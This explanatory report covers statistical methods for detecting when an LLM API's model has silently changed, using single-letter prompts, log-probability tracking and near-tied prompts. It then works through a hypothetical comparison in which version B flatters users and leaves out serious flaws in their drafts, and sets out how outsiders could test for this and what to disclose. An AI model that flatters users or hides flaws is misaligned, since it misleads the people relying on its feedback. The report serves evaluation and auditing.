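*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used 25 Wikipedia extracts of 100 characters each, in five languages, and had the model continue each one for up to 50 tokens. The test counts the positions at which two continuations have the same token. If continuations from the same source match more often than continuations from different sources, the two sources are probably running different models or different versions of the same model. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressing the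 model's weights to save money. It found that 11 of 31 commercial services running Llama models in summer 2024 differed from the versions Meta had released.

Gao and colleagues recommend testing on the user's own task, but one of their experiments suggests that prompts on one subject can reveal changes caused by training on another. When they trained a model further on computer code, tests with Wikipedia prompts detected the difference more than half the time after a single pass through the training data.

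Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the prompt to the letter "x". Their method records the log-probabilities of the likeliest first tokens in the reply. These vary slightly even when the model is the same, so the method averages them over repeated requests and computes

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the earlier and later samples, and n is the number of tokens. It then shuffles the two samples together many times to find out how often chance alone gives a difference as large as S.

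One study compared three methods on 290 altered versions of five small open models. The AUC is the chance that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one. The cost is for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Prompt | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice questions on algebra | 0.878 | $332 |
| 25 Wikipedia extracts | 0.670 | $146 |
| The letter "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |

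The single letter may be no more accurate than the algebra questions, since the intervals around their AUCs overlap, but it is over 2,000 times cheaper. Longer prompts improved its AUC by only about 0.01. The main restriction is that a service must reveal log-probabilities. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that restriction by finding prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two tokens. They set the temperature T, which controls how much chance enters the choice, as low as possible. If one token's internal score is 0.01 higher than the other's, the odds in its favour are exp(0.01/T). At T = 1, the odds are 1.01 to 1, and at T = 0.001 they are about 22,000 to 1. A tiny change in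 the model can therefore turn an even split into the same answer nearly every time.

To find such prompts, the method sends many very short strings three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Later, it sends five of them three times each. A prompt still evenly split between two answers would give three identical answers a quarter of the time, so one prompt would be poor evidence. All five would do so only about once in 1,000 tests.

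This method reached an AUC of 0.9 on small open models for about $2.20 a year. It then detected lasting changes in eight of 53 commercial services over 23 days of monitoring. A provider's public log confirmed one of these changes, in which a different model had replaced the original. The other seven lack direct confirmation, so the false-alarm rate is uncertain.

Prompts for agents can be equally artificial. *AgentProv* (2026) uses fixed templates in which a model chooses between tool options, and compares how often the model picks each one.

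Natural text seems to have little advantage over synthetic probes for detecting whether a model has changed at all. Further training usually alters all of a model's weights, so a prompt unrelated to that training can reveal the change. But detecting a change doesn't show whether users will notice it. The single-letter test could detect a single step of further training, which might be harmless.

The test can also miss changes that affect users. If the company sends "x" straight to the API, the prompt bypasses its own software and standing instructions, so a new instruction that made B flatter people wouldn't affect the result. The test could miss a fault on a few servers too, because fifteen short requests would have only about an 11% chance of hitting one that affects 0.8% of traffic. The company could run such a test every hour and repeat its flattery comparison after an alarm, but still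 compare versions whenever it changes its own product.

### Working without private logs

An outside group, such as a consumer organisation, can't sample the company's requests. It could instead sample requests from WildChat in which users ask for comments on a draft, and have both versions reply. WildChat is a poor guide to agentic work, so the group shouldn't use it to test an assistant that also sends the applications.

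Hidden reasoning makes flattery less difficult to detect than some other faults. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld the models' reasoning from the judge, errors in forecasting concealed uncertainty became roughly three times as large. With flattery, a reader can usually see from the draft and the reply that the assistant has failed to mention a serious flaw.

The group could also invite people to donate recent drafts. Volunteers may differ from typical users, but their requests would be newer than WildChat's. Either source could support the claim that B flatters more than A on those requests, but not that B flatters users in 3% of its replies.

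Readers can judge how far a result applies only if they know where the prompts came from. Sheahan and Carroll, for example, give the dates, method of collection and typical length of their WildChat conversations. For the invented comparison, the company might disclose the following:

| Detail | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Authors | Users wrote the 3,800 requests. In the test of causes, users wrote the 200 drafts, and staff added the flaws and messages. |
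| Dates | 1 to 14 September |
| Selection | Random, from users who allow this use of their data, without attached files |
| Editing | Software removed names and addresses from the requests |
| Earlier use | The team found the fault in a separate set of 1,000 requests, and neither version had trained on the 3,800 |
| Weights | None for the flattery rate. For harmful encouragement, 0.02 for risky requests and 1.98 for others |
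| Versions | The exact models, standing instructions and settings for A and B |
| Grader | Its model and prompt, the date the team froze them, and how often it agreed with people |

The company may be unable to publish the requests because of privacy, but it could publish the grader's prompt and a set of drafts written by staff. Outsiders could then repeat the test of whether a user's praise makes B leave out a flaw.
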